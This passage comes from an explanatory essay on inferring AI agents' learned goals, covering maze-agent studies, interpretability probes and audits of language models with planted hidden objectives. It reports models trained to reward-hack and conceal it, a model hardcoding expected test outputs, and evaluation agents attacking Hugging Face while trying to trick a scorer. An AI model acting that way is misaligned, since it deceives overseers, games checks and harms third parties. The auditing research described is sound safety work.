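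In the simplest version, all features are equally easy to learn. The goal has two features, so each receives half of whatever is still missing:

change in each feature's value = (v* − current value of the goal) / 2

With v* = 1 and all values starting at zero, this gives the following results.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
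| red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the values for "blue" and "diamond" don't change because training on the red cross doesn't update them. In the third, the red cross's colour already gives it a value of 0.50 when the second stage begins, so its value has to rise by only 0.50, and "cross" gains 0.25. The last two rows differ only in the order of the stages.

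In the third row, the red cross is now worth 1.00, but the red diamond is worth 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25. The modelled agent reaches the red cross as reliably as its second stage of training requires, but it would still choose the red diamond, its old target, if both were in the room. Tests that reuse the second stage's mazes would not reveal this, because those mazes contain no diamond.

The full model adds a matrix of feature strengths, so that "cross" can gain value faster than "black", and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters to 298 agents, including 190 they had trained with additional or different arrangements, mostly with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model identified the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.71% of clear cases, measured on the same data used to fit it. Accuracy drops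 to 79.03% when they disregard the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

A stricter test fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two. The table gives the average error, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices.

| Prediction for two-stage agents | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.378 |
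| Using only the last stage | 0.264 |
| Using both stages but ignoring their order | 0.202 |
| Full model | 0.185 |

More than half of the improvement over equal probabilities comes from knowing the last stage, and about a third from knowing the earlier stage. Brown and Young acknowledge that the order of the stages adds little. They trained each agent only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the individual cases.

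These numbers can't be assumed to hold for agents that follow instructions, because varied instructions give training more opportunities to separate colour from shape, and a pretrained backbone already has values from pretraining. But robot policies also learn in stages, so the study gives a reason to include objects from earlier stages in the test scenes.

### Looking for goals inside small agents

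If an agent stored its goal in one place, an inspector could read the goal there instead of testing the agent in many scenes. Attempts to find such a place in small reinforcement-learning agents have had mixed results.

One exploratory study examined a transformer of about 5 million parameters trained with PPO to play Craftax, an open-ended game similar to Minecraft. The agent received no language instructions and earned rewards for achievements such as crafting tools. The researcher trained linear probes to predict the next achievement, the next item the agent would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the raw observation were about as accurate. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned didn't make it pursue other goals.

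In this game, the surroundings and the inventory often make the next step obvious, so the hidden states had little to add to the raw observation. The tie between the two therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks a goal. The failed steering is stronger evidence that it lacks one, but it only rules out the directions that were tried.

The researcher next studied the agent's weights instead of its activations, training copies of the agent further on a single reward each, such as killing cows or placing stone on water, with a penalty for large weight changes. Transplanting only the most changed weights, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, into the original agent made it perform the new task as well as the retrained copy. Transplanting two sets at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both goals.

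This result locates only the added goal, not the original one. The penalty also favoured changes in few weights. The study suggests only that the agent seems to have partly adjustable reflexes tied to particular goals, and no general mechanism that someone could set to a goal of their choice.

An earlier project used a four-by-four grid with a purple key, a blue key and a third key of another colour. The reward switched between purple and blue every 15 rounds of experience. The small network relearned the target quickly after each switch, which suggested that the two policies shared most of their structure and differed in some compact goal component. The project had not yet located that component or carried out its plan to edit the network so that it would collect a key of a new colour. Fast relearning is weak evidence for such a component, since small changes spread over the network could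 have the same effect.

An instruction would have made both searches easier. In the key experiment, the observation didn't show which key was rewarded, so the agent's weights had to change whenever the rewarded key did. An agent told "purple" or "blue" could use the same weights for both keys, and the researcher could patch activations between the two runs.

At least one study has had clearer success. Brown and Young cite Mini and colleagues (2023), who found features inside a maze-solving agent that drove where it went. One of these features correlated only imperfectly with the intended goal, and editing it changed the agent's behaviour.

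### Audits of language models with planted objectives

The possible goals of a language model go far beyond colours, shapes and distances. To test whether people can still identify a model's goal, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask people who haven't been told the objective to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in how its answers are graded, and trained it further to conceal this. According to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*, three of the four teams of human auditors detected the objective. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Marks and colleagues also analysed eight auditing techniques. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In another, the model continues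 plain text outside the chat format. Both may bring out things that the model has learned not to reveal as an assistant.

Four teams are too few to compare techniques, and a team can play only once because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to one country's interests or inventing citations. They planted the behaviours by supervised fine-tuning, not by reinforcement learning in an environment. Half of the models learned from example conversations and half from documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess.

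The investigator could always chat with the audited model and in most conditions had one more tool. The investigator made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many text beginnings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed internal activations did worse than the best prompting tools. The activation tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with the more effective training against confessing.

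Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. For one model that argued against AI regulation, the investigator's success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because the active features pointed to the topic. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator never formed the right hypothesis, asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. An inspector who finds a feature for "nearest object" could easily make the same mistake by never considering distance.

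A second audit is more favourable to internal features. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models by training small sets of added weights. One objective was to promote an invented dessert brand. It then trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the hidden states that a reference set of features couldn't account for. For the brand objective, the features that differed most between triggering prompts and control prompts responded to text naming the brand. Suppressing the features identified by this comparison reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%, averaged over objectives and models. The suppression had to continue while the model wrote, because applying it only while the model read the prompt had no such effect.

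However, these auditors already had prompts that triggered the objective. Their method can identify the cause of a suspicious behaviour, but auditors working blind would first have to find the behaviour. Planted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerges over a long training run could be more spread out.

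One can also train the model to report its objective. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes models to report hidden objectives when questioned, including when the prompt supplies an innocent objective as a cover story. But the prompt also contained the hidden objectives, so the models only had to disclose text they were given. This differs from the case of an agent that has learned the goal "nearer ball", because that goal isn't written in its prompt.

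### Inferring a motive from records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, together with Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not by stealing answers. They had access to the agents' unedited reasoning chains and tens of thousands of messages between agents, in which the agents often stated this purpose. The agents could also already work out the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, so they had little reason to search for answers but still had reason to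 search for information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues attribute a later fall in activity partly to the agents' failure to find anything that would help them trick the scorer, but this is weaker evidence, because many agents stopped running at about the same time. Even in private reasoning, the reason an agent states may not be the cause of its action. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, at least 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, and OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report. They could not query the main model, so they could not run the most direct test, which is to tell new agents truthfully how the scorer works and see whether they still look for ways to learn about it.

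### Whether "goal" is the right word

Someone could object that describing these agents as having goals attributes too much to them. The Craftax agent looked more like a collection of reflexes than a system with a goal, and some of the behaviours in AuditBench, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are plainly habits. If "the agent's goal is the nearer ball" means only that the agent has gone to the nearer ball so far, the word "goal" adds no information.

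Attributing a learned goal to an agent is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new scenes. Brown and Young's results are the best example here. They fitted 24 scores per agent to three quarters of the 276 pairs of objects, and the scores predicted most of the clear choices in the remaining quarter. Unrelated habits would have needed a separate description for each pair, and knowing some of them wouldn't have helped predict the others. The agents also reached their objects in mazes they had never seen, which a memorised sequence of moves could not achieve.

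Still, a simple reflex to move towards crosses could produce high scores for crosses, and the tests don't show whether the agents plan. Many agents also reached neither object in a large share of episodes. A weak tendency to approach crosses may describe these agents better than a goal of reaching them.

A goal and a habit lead to different behaviour when the usual action stops serving the outcome. For example, a user might tell the model that promotes a dessert brand that they won't buy it if the model mentions it again. A model with the goal of raising sales should then stop mentioning the brand, while one with a habit of naming it should name it again. Similarly, the inspector could block the short route to the nearer ball in the room with two balls. An agent that pursues that ball should find a way round the barrier, while one that merely heads in its direction will get stuck.

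In each case the inspector has to write down the prediction before running the test, because afterwards they can nearly always think of a goal that fits the result.
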